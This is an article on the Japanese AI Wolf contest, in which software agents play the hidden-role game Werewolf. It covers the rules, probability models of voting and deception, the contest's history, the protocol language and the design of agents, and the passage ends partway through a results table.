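# The AI Wolf competition: hidden roles, deception and voting among AI agents that play Werewolf

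## Werewolf and the AI Wolf contest

AI Wolf (often written AIWolf) is a contest series from Japan in which computer programs play the party game Werewolf against each other. In Werewolf, also known as Mafia, each player has a secret role, and a small group that knows who its enemies are plays against a larger group that does not. Everyone talks, and at the end of each day the players vote one person out. The larger group wins by finding its hidden enemies, and the smaller group wins by surviving long enough. With no board and almost no equipment, players have to rely on what they say and how they vote, and those with hostile roles usually have to lie. University laboratories, companies and individual programmers have all entered programs, which the organisers call agents.

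### A game with five players

The contest calls a game set-up a village, and the smallest is the 5-player village. Suppose its players are Aya, Ben, Chika, Daisuke and Emi. A server acts as game master, dealing the roles at random and telling each player only its own role. Aya is the seer, who learns each night whether one player of her choice is a werewolf. Ben and Chika are villagers, who have no special power. These three make up the village side. Emi is the werewolf. Daisuke is the possessed, a human who wins when the werewolf wins but does not know who the werewolf is. He and Emi make up the werewolf side, though Emi does not know at the start that she has an ally.

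Day 0 is for greetings. That night Aya checks Ben and learns that he is human. On Day 1 she announces that she is the seer and that Ben is safe. Players call a public statement of one's role, true or false, a role claim or "coming out" (CO). Daisuke then falsely claims that he is the seer and that Chika is the werewolf. Ben cannot check either claim. He suspects that Aya cleared him only to win his trust, so he sides with Daisuke. Emi knows that Chika is not the werewolf, so she knows Daisuke is lying and can guess why. She votes with him. Chika gets three votes and Daisuke gets two, so Chika is executed, which means she is removed from the game by vote.

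During the night Emi attacks Aya, who also leaves the game. On Day 2 Ben can work out that Daisuke lied, since the game would have ended if Chika had been the werewolf. But Daisuke and Emi hold two of the three votes and vote Ben out. That leaves one werewolf and one human, so the werewolf side wins. If the first vote had eliminated Emi, the village side, including Chika and Aya, would have won immediately. A player's goal is its side's success, not its own survival, according to *AIWolfDial 2025*, the organisers' overview of that year's contest (Kano, Watanabe and colleagues, 2025).

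*Development of AI Wolf Server* (Toriumi, Kajiwara and colleagues, 2014) gives the exact end condition. The village side wins when no werewolf remains, and the werewolf side wins when humans no longer outnumber werewolves. The possessed counts as a human here, so Daisuke could have helped Emi even by getting himself executed. Later overviews say, more loosely, that the werewolf side wins when it outnumbers the village side. Read literally, that would have ended the example on the morning of Day 2, when Ben was alone against two opponents. Agents in the 2019 contest had scripts for a second day with both the werewolf and the possessed alive, which suggests that the contest uses the 2014 count.

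### Roles and villages

Larger villages have more werewolves and two extra roles on the village side, the medium and the bodyguard.

| Role | Side | Power | 5 players | 9 players | 13 players | 15 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Villager | Village | None | 2 | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| Seer | Village | Learns each night whether one chosen player is a werewolf | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Medium | Village | Learns whether an executed player was a werewolf | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
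| Bodyguard | Village | Protects one player each night from attack | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Possessed | Werewolf | None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Werewolf | Werewolf | Removes one human player each night, jointly with any other werewolves | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The werewolf side thus makes up two fifths of the smallest village and about a quarter of the largest. If there are several werewolves, they know each other and can "whisper", or exchange messages hidden from everyone else, including the possessed. A seer who checks the possessed gets the same result as for an ordinary villager (Wang, Osawa and colleagues, 2018, *Development of Real-World Agent System for Werewolf Game*), so this result does not prove that a player is on the villagers' side.

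Role names and numbers vary slightly between documents. The 2025 rules from AIWolfDial, the branch of the contest for agents that speak ordinary language, call the possessed the "madman" and the bodyguard the "knight". Kano and colleagues mention two werewolves in the introduction to their 2025 overview, but the official rules and the game counts both give three for the 13-player village. The 2014 design also had a pair of "freemasons", villagers who knew each other's identity from the start, but none of the four villages in the table uses them.

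Each morning, the server announces whom the werewolves removed and checks whether a side has won. The players then discuss and vote, and the player with the most votes is out of the game. At night, the roles with powers act. In the usual format, the server asks each agent for one utterance per turn and shuffles the speaking order every turn, so an agent in a 5-player village may speak twice in a row or wait through eight utterances by others. An agent answers "Skip" when it has nothing to add and "Over" when it has finished talking for the day. Agents send their votes and night-time choices to the server separately from the talk, so an agent can announce one vote and cast another.

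### Why Werewolf

When the project started, programs had already beaten the world's best at chess and a professional at shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. Both are games of complete information, in which each player sees the whole position. Toriumi and colleagues chose Werewolf because its players hide the most important information and win or lose by conversation. Poker also involves hidden information, but poker players know who their opponents are, while villagers in Werewolf have to find out.

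In their 2014 paper, Toriumi and colleagues list abilities that game-playing programs had rarely needed: judging a situation from what others say, winning their trust, deceiving them and seeing through their lies. They emphasise layered beliefs. A werewolf posing as the seer has to keep track of its real role, the role another player thinks it has, and how much that player realises about the pretence. Their long-term aim was an agent that could take a human player's place and be enjoyable to play with as well as strong. They wanted it to persuade as a person would and sometimes let itself be fooled.

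By 2016, Toriumi, Inaba and colleagues were proposing Werewolf as a standard problem for AI to follow chess, Go and shogi, in *Development of Game AI by using Collective Intelligence*. The game also appealed to researchers on dialogue systems, because it is difficult to judge whether a program converses well. Kano, Aranha and colleagues (2019) argued in *AIWolfDial 2019* that Werewolf tests this, because a player who gives vague or contradictory answers looks suspicious and loses. This works only if the other players notice, which is far from certain when they are programs too. The organisers have never relied on this test alone, and people also read the game logs and judge the conversation.

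Werewolf is also difficult to use as a measure of skill because one player's skill cannot determine the outcome, as the contest's partners at the University of Tsukuba point out on their *AIWolf Project* page. If the others vote more or less at random, a good player cannot do better than chance.

### Two divisions

The contest has two main divisions. In the protocol division, agents exchange statements in a small artificial language with fixed keywords, and the organisers rank them by win rate. In the natural-language division, agents speak English or Japanese, and human readers also compare their speech. Protocol agents play at high speed, and each trial at the 2019 international contest had a hundred games. Natural-language agents run on their teams' own machines and connect to the organisers' server over the internet, so a team can use a commercial language model (a neural network trained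 on text) to write its lines. These games take minutes each, and in 2025 each team played about 75 in the 5-player village. The rules of this division forbid emoji and other unpronounceable symbols because the organisers hope eventually to have robots play the game aloud.

The time limits have also changed because language models are slow. An agent once had five seconds to answer. The organisers raised this to five minutes in 2023, when they expected many teams to call services such as ChatGPT, and cut it to one minute in 2024. In 2025 an agent could speak four times a day, using at most 125 characters each time, excluding spaces, or 250 if it addressed another player by name.

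### From CEDEC to the AIWolfDial workshops

Werewolf comes from Mafia, which Fong (2017), in *Japanese chatbots impersonate werewolves*, traces to Russia in 1987. The American company Looney Labs published the card game "Are You a Werewolf?" in 2001. In Japan, people also played on internet bulletin boards, and the best known, Werewolf BBS, had hosted thousands of games by 2014. The AI Wolf project took its basic rules from that site, partly so that the site's game logs could help in designing agents.

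Fong dates the project to 2013. The group around Fujio Toriumi of the University of Tokyo included Hirotaka Osawa, Michimasa Inaba, Daisuke Katagami, Kosuke Shinoda and Hitoshi Matsubara, from five other Japanese universities. In *AI Wolf Contest*, Toriumi, Osawa and colleagues (2017) compared their approach to RoboCup, the long-running robot football tournament. The organisers provide a common platform, outsiders compete on it, and researchers learn from their programs. Yoshinobu Kano of Shizuoka University is the lead author of the overviews of the natural-language division.

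"Mini games" began in 2014 at a game-AI tournament in Tokyo, which may be why some accounts start the series that year. The main contest began in 2015 at CEDEC, a large Japanese conference for game developers. That year 38 agents entered and 15 reached the final. The contest returned to CEDEC every summer until 2018. The 2017 edition used the 5-player village and offered a grand prize of 100,000 yen, about $900 at the time.

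In 2019 the contest went international as a league of the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC), whose other leagues dealt with bargaining, supply chains and the board game Diplomacy. Werewolf fits there because it involves building coalitions. An agent has to find the players who share its interests, avoid those who only pretend to, and arrange a vote that suits its side. *Challenges and Main Results of the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2019* (Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues, 2020) reports that 94 people registered and 74 submitted agents, 43 of which the organisers disqualified for bugs. All 15 finalists came from Japanese institutions, which Aydoğan and colleagues attribute partly to poor English translations of the manuals. The contest stayed with ANAC until 2021 and moved to the IEEE Conference on Games in 2022, according to *人狼知能コンテスト 2024冬季国内大会自然言語部門の概要*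 (狩野, 渡邉 and colleagues, 2025), a report on a domestic contest held in Japanese.

The natural-language division held its first AIWolfDial workshop in Tokyo on 29 October 2019, at the International Conference on Natural Language Generation (INLG). Five teams entered, but only one had an agent that spoke English, so the organisers used Google's translation service between it and the Japanese agents. AIWolfDial returned in September 2023 as one of the conference's shared challenges rather than a numbered workshop. According to *AIWolfDial 2023* (Kano, Watanabe and colleagues, 2023), seven teams entered eight agents, most of which used ChatGPT.

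The second workshop followed on 24 September 2024. Eight teams entered Japanese agents, and five of them also entered English ones (Kano, Sahashi and colleagues, 2024, *AIWolfDial 2024*). The contest at the third workshop, held in Hanoi on 30 October 2025, was in English only. Eight teams took part, and it was the first international contest to include the 13-player village. Only six of the teams entered the 13-player game, so the organisers filled the remaining seats with duplicates of those teams' agents.

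### The 2026 contest

For 2026 the organisers replaced the 13-player village with a 9-player one, which is easier to fill with different teams' agents. They also offered two tracks, both only in English. In the Turn-Based Track, an agent speaks when the server prompts it, as in earlier years, and teams play both the 5-player and the 9-player village. In the Anytime Utterance Track, teams play only the 5-player village, and an agent may speak at any moment once the day has begun, up to four times a day. Whispering requires two werewolves, so it occurs only in the 9-player village of the Turn-Based Track. *Beyond What to Say* (2026), a paper on an agent for that year's task, describes whispering as a way for the pair to coordinate.

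AIWolfDial's call for participation set out two online rounds, each timed to a deadline for papers. Matches in the first round were to start on 6 July, with results on 10 July, five days before submissions closed for the main INLG conference. The second round was to start on 3 August, with results on 10 August, in time for papers to the workshop itself. Teams could enter both rounds or only the second, but first had to complete a game on the official server to check their connection. The organisers scheduled no separate final, but kept the option of selecting the top teams by win rate and human judgement and compiling statistics from the matches those teams had already played against each other. The fourth AIWolfDial workshop was to meet alongside INLG in Utrecht between 17 and 21 October.

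## How the rules make deception pay

In AI Wolf, a lie or a correct guess about the votes helps an agent only by making its side more likely to win. The rules give no points for lying, catching a liar or forecasting a vote. In the protocol division, win rate alone decides which 15 teams reach the final and which of them wins it, under the AIWolf (2023) rules. The natural-language division also has people judge the agents' speech, but its games still end in a win shared by the whole side. The baseline for estimating how much lies and correct guesses can help is a game in which nobody learns anything and nobody has anything to lie about.

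### Executions at random

Suppose that each day's execution hits a player drawn at random, and that nobody uses a special power. Let n be the number of players alive at dawn, w the number of werewolves among them, and f(w, n) the village side's chance of winning. The draw hits a werewolf with probability w/n and a human otherwise. The werewolves then remove a human during the night, so the next day begins with two players fewer:

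f(w, n) = (w/n) × f(w − 1, n − 2) + ((n − w)/n) × f(w, n − 2)

The end condition supplies the starting values: f(0, n) = 1, and f = 0 once the werewolves equal or outnumber the humans.

The 5-player village is small enough to work out by hand, starting from the end. With three players left, one vote remains, and it eliminates the werewolf with probability 1/3. With five players, the first vote eliminates the werewolf with probability 1/5, and the other 4/5 of games continue to the final three. The village side's chance of winning is therefore 1/5 + 4/5 × 1/3 = 7/15, or 46.7%. The same steps give the figures for the larger villages.

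| Village | Werewolves | Village side's chance | Players at the last vote if no werewolf has been executed | Werewolf side's votes then, if the possessed is alive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 players | 1 | 46.7% | 3 | 2 |
| 9 players | 2 | 29.8% | 5 | 3 |
| 13 players | 3 | 20.8% | 7 | 4 |
| 15 players | 3 | 24.5% | 7 | 4 |

*A mathematical model of the Mafia game* (Migdał, 2010) introduced this recurrence and gives an exact formula for its solution. Migdał also noticed that an extra villager can hurt the village. If a villager were added to the 5-player village, the village side's chance of winning would fall from 46.7% to 37.5%, because there would still be time for only two votes and each would be less likely to hit the werewolf. Even totals are bad for the village under the contest's rule, and all four of the contest's villages have an odd number of players. In Migdał's version, odd totals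 are the bad ones because the werewolves need a strict majority to win.

Without special roles, the village can do no better than execute players at random. Braverman, Etesami and Mossel (2008) proved this in *Mafia* using a simple procedure. All players announce a number at the same moment, and the remainder when the sum is divided by the number of players determines whom everyone must vote for. The result is random if at least one honest player chooses at random, and an honest majority can enforce it. No other scheme does better, because the werewolves can copy whatever the villagers do until they have a majority themselves. Werewolves therefore lose nothing by hiding in this version of the game.

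Braverman and colleagues also studied how many werewolves give both sides an equal chance of winning. Without special roles, that number grows only with the square root of the number of players. In their simulations it was about 0.64 times the square root, so a game of 10,000 players would need about 64 werewolves to be even. For 15 players the formula gives about 2.5, and the AI Wolf competition uses three. The comparison is rough because the formula applies to large groups and the game they studied continues until one side is eliminated.

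*A Theoretical Study of Mafia Games* (Yao, 2008) argues that the theorem by Braverman and colleagues does not establish the square-root law, and offers a counterexample. The objection looks mistaken, because the limits in the counterexample change with the number of players, while the theorem requires fixed limits. The paper is still useful because it gives explicit upper and lower bounds on the werewolves' chance of winning, both roughly proportional to the number of werewolves divided by the square root of the total number of players. It also proves a wider conjecture by Braverman and colleagues that if days make up only a fraction α of all rounds, the break-even number of werewolves grows as the total number of players raised to the power α.

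None of this mathematics covers conversation. Migdał deliberately left out the debate, calling it extremely difficult to formalise, and assumed that players don't react to each other's behaviour. In *Mathematical models of werewolf with execution probabilities and attack probabilities*, Miyata and Arakawa (2019) made the chances of execution and attack adjustable and compared the model with logs of real games. The baseline is useful as a reference point for measuring the effects of talk and deduction, but it predicts actual results poorly. *人狼知能における人狼陣営の勝率を上げる人狼陣営の場面ごとの行動の分析* (吉野, 2023), a student study of match logs, reports that no agent in the 2022 protocol final won as many as 30% of its games on the werewolf side.

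### Voting together

Braverman and colleagues' procedure requires players to make announcements simultaneously, which AI Wolf doesn't allow. Agents in the protocol division speak one after another in random order, so the last to speak could choose a number that sends the vote to someone else. The villagers could instead each vote at random, but that would leave them with no defence against players who coordinate.

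Knight (2026), in *Vote-Left*, calculated how much the village side loses when werewolves coordinate their votes in *The Traitors*, a television game with much the same structure and the same end condition as AI Wolf. With seven players and two werewolves, which is what remains of a 9-player village after one wrong execution, the village side's chance of winning is 22.9% if all votes are random and 10.4% if the two werewolves always pick the same target. With eleven players and three werewolves, it drops from 16.5% to 1.1%. A lone werewolf gains nothing from this tactic because it has nobody to coordinate with.

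In the 5-player village, the werewolf's only possible partner is the possessed. Suppose again that executions and attacks are random. If the first vote misses the werewolf, the execution and the attack remove two of the four humans, so the possessed survives in half of these games. In that half, the final three are the werewolf, the possessed and one player from the village side. If the two allies identify each other and vote together, the village side cannot win. Its chance over the whole game falls to 1/5 + 4/5 × 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/3.

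The village side's chance of winning falls further, to 4/15 (26.7%), if the werewolf recognises its ally on Day 1 and spares it during the night. The possessed then reaches the final three in three quarters of the games that continue past Day 1. The werewolf side therefore gains 20 percentage points over the baseline if its two members recognise each other in time, even without deceiving any villager. However, the possessed usually makes itself recognisable by lying, as Daisuke did when he accused Chika.

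The last two columns of the table show that the same thing can happen in every village. If the werewolves have all survived to the last vote, they are one short of a majority, and the possessed supplies the missing vote. Secrecy is then no longer useful, so the agent in *Beyond What to Say* is instructed that, if it is the possessed and still alive on Day 2, it should openly call on the werewolf to join it in a majority vote. The remaining villager now has a reason to lie as well, because if it also claims to be the possessed, the werewolf may not know which of the two is its ally.

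*Optimal Strategy in Werewolf Game* (Wang, 2024) describes a similar situation in a game without the possessed role. When werewolves make up exactly half of the voters, they can stop hiding and all vote for one villager, which guarantees them at least a tie. AI Wolf's end condition ends the game before such a vote can happen.

Knight proposes a defence against coordinated voting. The players agree on a fixed order, and each votes for the next surviving player in it. Everyone gets one vote, so all the players are tied and the victim is chosen at random. Anyone who votes differently stands out, and the others execute that player the next day. AI Wolf's tie rule in the protocol division would allow this. After a tie, the players vote once more, without talking first, and can choose anyone. If there is still a tie, the server picks one of the tied players at random.

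The threat has two weaknesses in AI Wolf. Near the end of the game it comes too late, because the werewolves can win before the others can punish them. In Knight's model this happens once the number of players is down to twice the number of werewolves plus two. The model also assumes that a player must survive to share the prize, as on television. In AI Wolf an executed player still wins if its side does, so it may accept the punishment in order to cast a useful vote. Knight checked what werewolves would gain from such sacrifices if they cared only about their side. They gained in eight of the positions he examined, all close to the end, and by at most 1.9 percentage points. But his game leaves out the possessed, a role in AI Wolf that can break the agreement, take the punishment and make the village waste a day without putting any werewolf at risk.

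### What a believed seer is worth

The next calculation includes the seer in the 5-player village, who reports truthfully on Day 1. It assumes that nobody else may claim the role and that the possessed behaves like a villager. With probability 1/4, the seer has found the werewolf, and the village side wins at once. Otherwise the seer has cleared a human, and a random vote among the other three players finds the werewolf with probability 1/3. If that vote fails, the werewolf removes the seer overnight. This leaves the cleared player, the werewolf and one other human, so a random vote between the two suspects succeeds with probability 1/2. The village side's overall chance of winning is therefore 1/4 + 3/4 × (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2), or 75%.

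One player whom the others believe therefore raises the village side's win rate from 46.7% to 75%. Wang simulated games under the same ban on false claims, which he calls the honesty rule, and got a similar result. The village side won 70% of games with four villagers, a seer and one werewolf. His figure is lower because the werewolf in his version attacks before the first vote and sometimes kills the seer.

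The whole difference could be lost if someone makes the villagers doubt the seer. In the real game any player may claim to be the seer, and Wang could not compute an optimal strategy for that case. He did prove that the villagers cannot have a rule for completely trusting some kind of claim, because the werewolves would learn the rule and one of them would make exactly that claim.

In *Analysis of Strategies in Werewolf Game by Three Players*, Osawa and Satoh analyzed the smallest game in which such claims matter. It has one villager, one werewolf and a seer who knows from the start which player is the werewolf. The players each make one statement at the same time, then vote. If each player receives one vote, the result is a draw. Osawa and Satoh examined all 108 combinations of statements and votes without assigning probabilities to them.

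They found that telling the truth is not always best for the seer. Suppose the villager happens to pose as the seer and accuse the werewolf, while the werewolf poses as the seer and accuses the real one. The seer can then get a draw by keeping quiet, but may lose by telling the truth, because that confuses the villager. If the seer regards a draw as a loss, however, an honest accusation is always at least as good as the alternatives. The werewolf should then pose as the seer too, and the villager has no clearly best statement. The contest falls between these two cases, because a tie that survives the revote is settled at random, which still gives the village side a chance.

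Tamai (2019) returned to this model in *Analyis of Strategies in Werewolf Game by 3 Players Considering Voting Behaviour* and let the players anticipate each other's votes. This made the reasonable way to vote quite different, so forecasting votes can be valuable even though nobody scores the forecasts.

Braverman and colleagues proved that in very large games with a single seer, the werewolves need a fixed share of all players for an even game, whereas without a seer they need only the square root of the number of players. The seer in their proof stays silent for a long time and collects the names of humans, which are more useful than the names of werewolves. The seer then secretly sends the list to everyone on it and asks the village to execute the seer. After the execution, the game master reveals the seer's role, which proves that the list is genuine, and the people on the list can coordinate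 their votes much as the werewolves do. If several players claim to be the seer, the village executes all of them.

Hardly any of this applies to AI Wolf. Its villagers have no private channel, and the protocol division does not reveal the roles of dead players. Executing every claimant would also fail in a 5-player village, because if the seer and the possessed both claim, executing them uses both of the village's votes and leaves the werewolf alive.

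### What each role stands to gain

The seer has to choose between speaking while it can and waiting to learn more. Wang's simulations suggest that it should reveal everything in the first round when there are four villagers and one werewolf, but wait until the fourth when there are twelve villagers and one or two werewolves. Waiting is risky in a 5-player village because there are at most two votes and no bodyguard. Claiming to be the seer is also risky. In the logs that 吉野 analysed, werewolves had a win rate of 0.901 when they attacked a player who had made that claim. Selection must explain some of that rate, because werewolves can attack only in games that they have not already lost.

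A villager has no results to report, so it naturally tends to be open and hope that others believe it. It can also help its side by lying. Wang mentions villagers who pose as the seer to draw the werewolves' attack and give the real seer another night, though the lie may also mislead the rest of the village. In larger villages, the bodyguard does best to hide its role, since the werewolves would otherwise kill it first and then go after the seer. The medium has a reason to speak as soon as the village has executed somebody. Because the roles of the dead are hidden, the medium's report is the only direct evidence of whether the executed player was a werewolf, which also makes the role worth faking.

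A werewolf that poses as the seer makes the real seer less credible but attracts attention. In the 5-player village, executing the werewolf ends the game. In larger villages, losing one werewolf can be worthwhile if the lie has divided the village. The werewolves there can also plan the lie together, and the AIWolf rules suggest using the whispers before the first full day to discuss "general strategies such as fake role claims".

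Staying quiet is also risky for the werewolf. If the villagers expect the possessed to pose as the seer, and exactly two players claim the role, they can infer that the werewolf is one of the other three. If the werewolf sometimes claims to be the seer, this inference is no longer reliable.

Bi and Tanaka (2015), in *Strategies of the werewolf game without conversations*, found the same need for unpredictability in a game with a seer and a bodyguard. They kept the roles of the dead hidden, as the contest does, and restricted both sides' actions so that a computer could search for strategies that neither side could improve on by much. The best strategies choose at random among several actions, some of them counterintuitive. Wang also cites a later calculation of this kind on the "stealth werewolf" strategy, in which all the werewolves pose as ordinary villagers. In it, the seer reveals their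 role on the first day and the bodyguard never does. The human side then wins more than half of the games with the usual number of werewolves, so hiding alone looks like a poor plan for the werewolves when there is a seer.

The possessed has the least to lose. Executing the werewolf on Day 1 would win the game for the village. If the village executes the possessed instead, it is left with one random vote among three players and a 1/3 chance of winning. If the possessed survives and identifies the werewolf, the village has no chance. The possessed therefore does better to survive, but its execution also helps its side. Ito and Grimbergen (2017), in *Research into a Werewolf Game AI*, tested tactics that human players use and found that drawing execution votes onto oneself raised the win rate by 5%, while falsely claiming to be a villager made no difference. The possessed does not know who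 the werewolf is, so if it accuses one of the other four players at random, it will name its own werewolf one time in four.

### A hundred games with the same opponents

The server in the protocol division does not reveal the roles of executed players, which gives a lie time to work. If it did, a false accusation would be exposed as soon as the village acted on it. In the 5-player village this often happens anyway, as it did to Daisuke. In a village with two or three werewolves, the game continues whether or not the executed player was one, so the accuser can keep up the pretence for days.

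Roles stay secret until the end of the game, when the server sends every agent the full list. Protocol agents play in sets of 100 games against the same opponents, with roles dealt again for each game. An agent keeps its number and memory throughout the set, so after each game it can check who lied and how the liars behaved. The server deletes that copy of the agent when the set ends. Finalists play equal numbers of 5-player and 15-player sets.

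This makes a reputation worth having. In a 5-player set, an agent can expect to be the seer, the possessed and the werewolf about 20 times each. If it claims to be the seer whenever it is the seer or the possessed, half of its claims are true. If it also makes the claim as the werewolf, only a third are. Opponents who keep count will believe it less, even in the games in which it really is the seer. Never lying also has a drawback, because opponents can rule the agent out as the seer on days when it makes no claim. The best policy therefore depends on how well the other four agents learn from earlier games.

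Agents in the natural-language division have much less information for judging one another. Under the 2025 AIWolf Contest rules, the server generates a new name, age, gender and personality for each agent in every game, so an agent that lied in one game has a different name in the next.

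## The artificial language of the protocol division and its agents

Agents in the protocol division communicate in the AIWolf protocol, an artificial language in which every statement has a fixed form and a fixed meaning. It has a small set of keywords for roles, suspicions, votes and the results of night-time checks, which are the things Werewolf players discuss most. A program can interpret a statement by looking up its keywords, so an agent can easily tell what its opponents said, which it needs to do to keep count of their lies. Entrants can therefore work on strategy without having to handle natural language.

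The organisers meant this as a first step towards an agent that can play with people, according to a grant report from the University of Electro-Communications, whose researchers worked on the protocol. The researchers also used the protocol to study how an agent might represent other players' thinking. They built agents with one model of the roles as the agent sees them and another as the other players see them.

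### Keywords and nested messages

A simple message consists of a keyword, the player it concerns and, if needed, a role or a result. Players have numbers instead of names. `ESTIMATE Agent[03] WEREWOLF` means "I think Agent 3 is a werewolf". If Agent 1 sends `COMINGOUT Agent[01] SEER`, it is claiming to be the seer. The 2023 AIWolf rules allow 23 kinds of message, and the table lists most of them.

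| Keywords | Use |
|---|---|
| ESTIMATE, COMINGOUT | Give an opinion about a player's role; declare a role |
| DIVINATION, DIVINED | Name the player the seer will check; report the result of a check |
| IDENTIFIED | Report what the medium learned about an executed player |
| GUARD, GUARDED | Name the player the bodyguard will protect, or has protected |
| VOTE, VOTED | Announce a vote; report a past vote |
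| ATTACK | Name a target for the werewolves |
| AGREE, DISAGREE | Respond to an earlier message |
| REQUEST | Ask one player, or any player, to do something |
| BECAUSE, AND, NOT, DAY | Give a reason; join statements; deny a statement; say on which day something happened |
| SKIP, OVER | Pass; stop talking for the day |

Some keywords take whole messages as their contents. `REQUEST ANY (VOTE Agent[03])` asks everyone to vote for Agent 3. BECAUSE takes two messages, first the reason and then the conclusion, and either can contain further messages. An example from Aydoğan and colleagues, written in the same notation, is `BECAUSE (AND (NOT Agent[03] VOTE Agent[04]) (COMINGOUT Agent[04] WEREWOLF)) (VOTE Agent[03])`. It means "Agent 3 didn't vote for Agent 4, and Agent 4 was a werewolf, so I'm voting for Agent 3."

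Aya and Daisuke can conduct their quarrel in the 5-player example with only a few messages. Aya is Agent 1, Ben is 2, Chika is 3, Daisuke is 4 and Emi is 5. Aya sends `COMINGOUT Agent[01] SEER` and `DIVINED Agent[02] HUMAN`, meaning "I am the seer. I checked Ben, and he is human." Daisuke sends `COMINGOUT Agent[04] SEER`, `DIVINED Agent[03] WEREWOLF` and `REQUEST ANY (VOTE Agent[03])`, meaning "I am the seer. I checked Chika, and she is a werewolf. Everyone, vote for her." Chika can reply with `BECAUSE (Agent[04] DIVINED Agent[03] WEREWOLF) (ESTIMATE Agent[04] WEREWOLF)`, meaning "Daisuke says he checked me and found a werewolf, so I think he is the werewolf."

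Ben can send `ESTIMATE Agent[01] POSSESSED` to say that he suspects Aya, but he cannot explain that she may have cleared him only to win his trust, because the language has no words for motives.

In *Middle Expression and Its Converter from Natural Language for Conversation Game "Mafia"*, Minowa and Kano describe an earlier, more limited version of the language, with 21 words and only simple sentences that couldn't include conditions or reasons. For the 2019 contest, the organisers added seven operators, including BECAUSE. Chika could then say why she suspected Daisuke, and another agent could in principle check her reasoning.

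### What the server asks of an agent

A protocol agent is a program that waits for the server to call its functions. The AIWolf rules define eleven functions that every agent must have. Four only receive information. The server calls one at the start of the game, one at the start of each day, one at the end of the game, and one before almost every other call to deliver the latest state of play. Another four, named vote, attack, guard and divine, return the number of a player. The server calls attack only for the werewolves, guard only for the bodyguard and divine only for the seer. Two more, talk and whisper, return a message in the protocol language, and the eleventh returns the agent's name.

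An agent can send ten messages a day, not counting Skip and Over. The day's talk ends when every agent has sent Over, when all of them have skipped three times in a row, or after 20 turns. On the first day of discussion, 15 players can therefore send up to 150 messages. The werewolves whisper after the execution and then vote on a victim. Ties follow the same rule as in the execution vote.

The server tolerates some mistakes, for example by replacing a vote to execute a dead player with a random vote. Crashes are more serious. Teams upload their programs to the organisers, who run them on a Linux machine, where an agent that works on its team's own computer may fail. To catch such failures, the 2023 organisers ran practice games before both the preliminary round and the final. An agent that caused an error dropped out of the practice games until its team submitted a repaired version, and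 teams could download the logs of their own games to find the fault.

Teams that qualify for the final on win rate can improve their agents before it, but they must submit their source code and a description of their method or lose their place. The organisers then publish the code under an open-source licence so that next year's entrants can build on this year's best agents. Their paper *ゲームプログラミング大会を用いた集合知的ゲームAI開発手法* calls this approach "collective intelligence". In 2023 they also gave a prize for shared tools such as code libraries and game viewers, according to AIWolf's *The 5th International AI Werewolf Competition Infrastructure Division*.

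### How the agents decide

An agent can read the messages in a very simple way. The agent in *A Novel Weighted Ensemble Learning Based Agent for the Werewolf Game* (Khan and Aranha, 2022) uses keywords to sort other players' remarks about it into friendly and hostile ones. For example, it treats ESTIMATE followed by VILLAGER as friendly and ESTIMATE followed by WEREWOLF as hostile. It then counts the remarks of each kind to predict who will vote against it.

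An agent's harder task is deciding what to believe and how to act on it. Nine of the 15 finalists in the 2019 international league relied on hand-written scripts, according to Aydoğan and colleagues. Some scripts had rules for when to reveal a role, and others had rules for trying to eliminate the agent that had won the most, or the fewest, earlier games.

Five other finalists, including the winner, Takeda, used machine learning to estimate which side each player was on. The remaining finalist, Fisherman, contained copies of three winners from the previous Japanese contest and chose one of them to play each game. It used a "multi-armed bandit" strategy, a standard method that tries every option and increasingly favours those that have worked well. Because agents met the same opponents for 100 games, Fisherman could switch to another copy if one did badly against a particular group.

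A program can also estimate roles without machine learning. *論理的思考に基づく人狼プレイヤーエージェントの現状と改善* (杉山, 2024), a master's thesis from Nara Women's University, examined agents that students there had built with Jason, a platform for programming agents with explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. These agents contain a table that lists the probabilities of a player's possible roles in different situations. If a player claims to be the seer and reports that the agent is a werewolf when it is a villager, the report is false, and the table gives the claimant a 70% chance of being the possessed and a 30% chance of being a werewolf. If the claimant instead accused a player whom the werewolves later killed, the accusation was also false, because werewolves cannot attack one another, and the chances are 80% and 20%.

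Both rules are based on sound deductions about who must be lying, but 杉山 found little justification for the exact percentages, which earlier students had set by hand after reading games on Werewolf BBS.

Using a single score for several purposes can also cause problems. The Jason agents turned their role estimates into a suspicion score, which they used to choose both whom to vote for and whom the bodyguard should protect. 杉山 ran 100 games with four Jason agents and eleven of the organisers' sample agents. The Jason bodyguard spent only 6% of its nights protecting a player who had claimed to be the seer, and 76% protecting players who had claimed no role. 杉山 thinks this is likely because players who claim special roles attract suspicion, which made the bodyguard less likely to protect them. In a matching set of games with Basket, the winner of the 2022 international contest, the bodyguard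 protected a claimed seer 58% of the time. Some of those claimants were surely lying, but a bodyguard that avoids everyone who claims to be the seer also leaves the real one unprotected.

### Agents that say little

The reasons and logical connectives added in 2019 let agents say much more to one another, but none of the leading agents in that year's league used them heavily. Aydoğan and colleagues found very little back-and-forth between players. The successful agents mostly refined their estimates of the other players' roles and acted on them. The organisers described the agents as stuck in a "wait and detect" strategy, a local optimum from which small changes bring no improvement, and hoped that future entrants would find ways to exploit it.

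杉山's experiments suggest that little had changed three years later. In 100 games, the four Basket agents never used BECAUSE and never sent REQUEST ANY to ask for votes. A group of 15 sample agents used BECAUSE 1,711 times in the same number of games and sent 39,425 requests for votes, about 7% of which asked the others to vote for the speaker itself.

An earlier project in the same laboratory tested whether giving reasons would help agents win. Its four Jason agents could explain their suspicions with BECAUSE and change their votes in response to other agents' explanations. They played 300 games with this ability and 300 without it, each time alongside eleven sample agents that could also give reasons, and they won less often with it. This does not show that reasons are useless in Werewolf, because the agents did not examine the arguments. They decided whose request to follow by comparing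 how suspicious the speaker and the accused seemed, so a bad estimate could lead them to follow the wrong player. A reason can improve a vote only if the agent receiving it can assess it, and agents that mostly wait and detect do not need to assess reasons.

### Contest results

The 2019 ANAC league used only the 15-player village. Takeda won with a win rate of 60% overall and 68% as a villager. Most finalists had started from copies of winning agents from the previous Japanese contest, so the published code had clearly reached other teams, and it may have encouraged them to play alike. Bugs were still a problem, and the organisers disqualified two of the 15 finalists.

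Khan and Aranha later tested their agent against four from the contest, with three runs in each village. Takeda won most often in both.

| Agent | 5-player village | 15-player village |
|---|---|---|
| Takeda | 65.3% | 52.6% |
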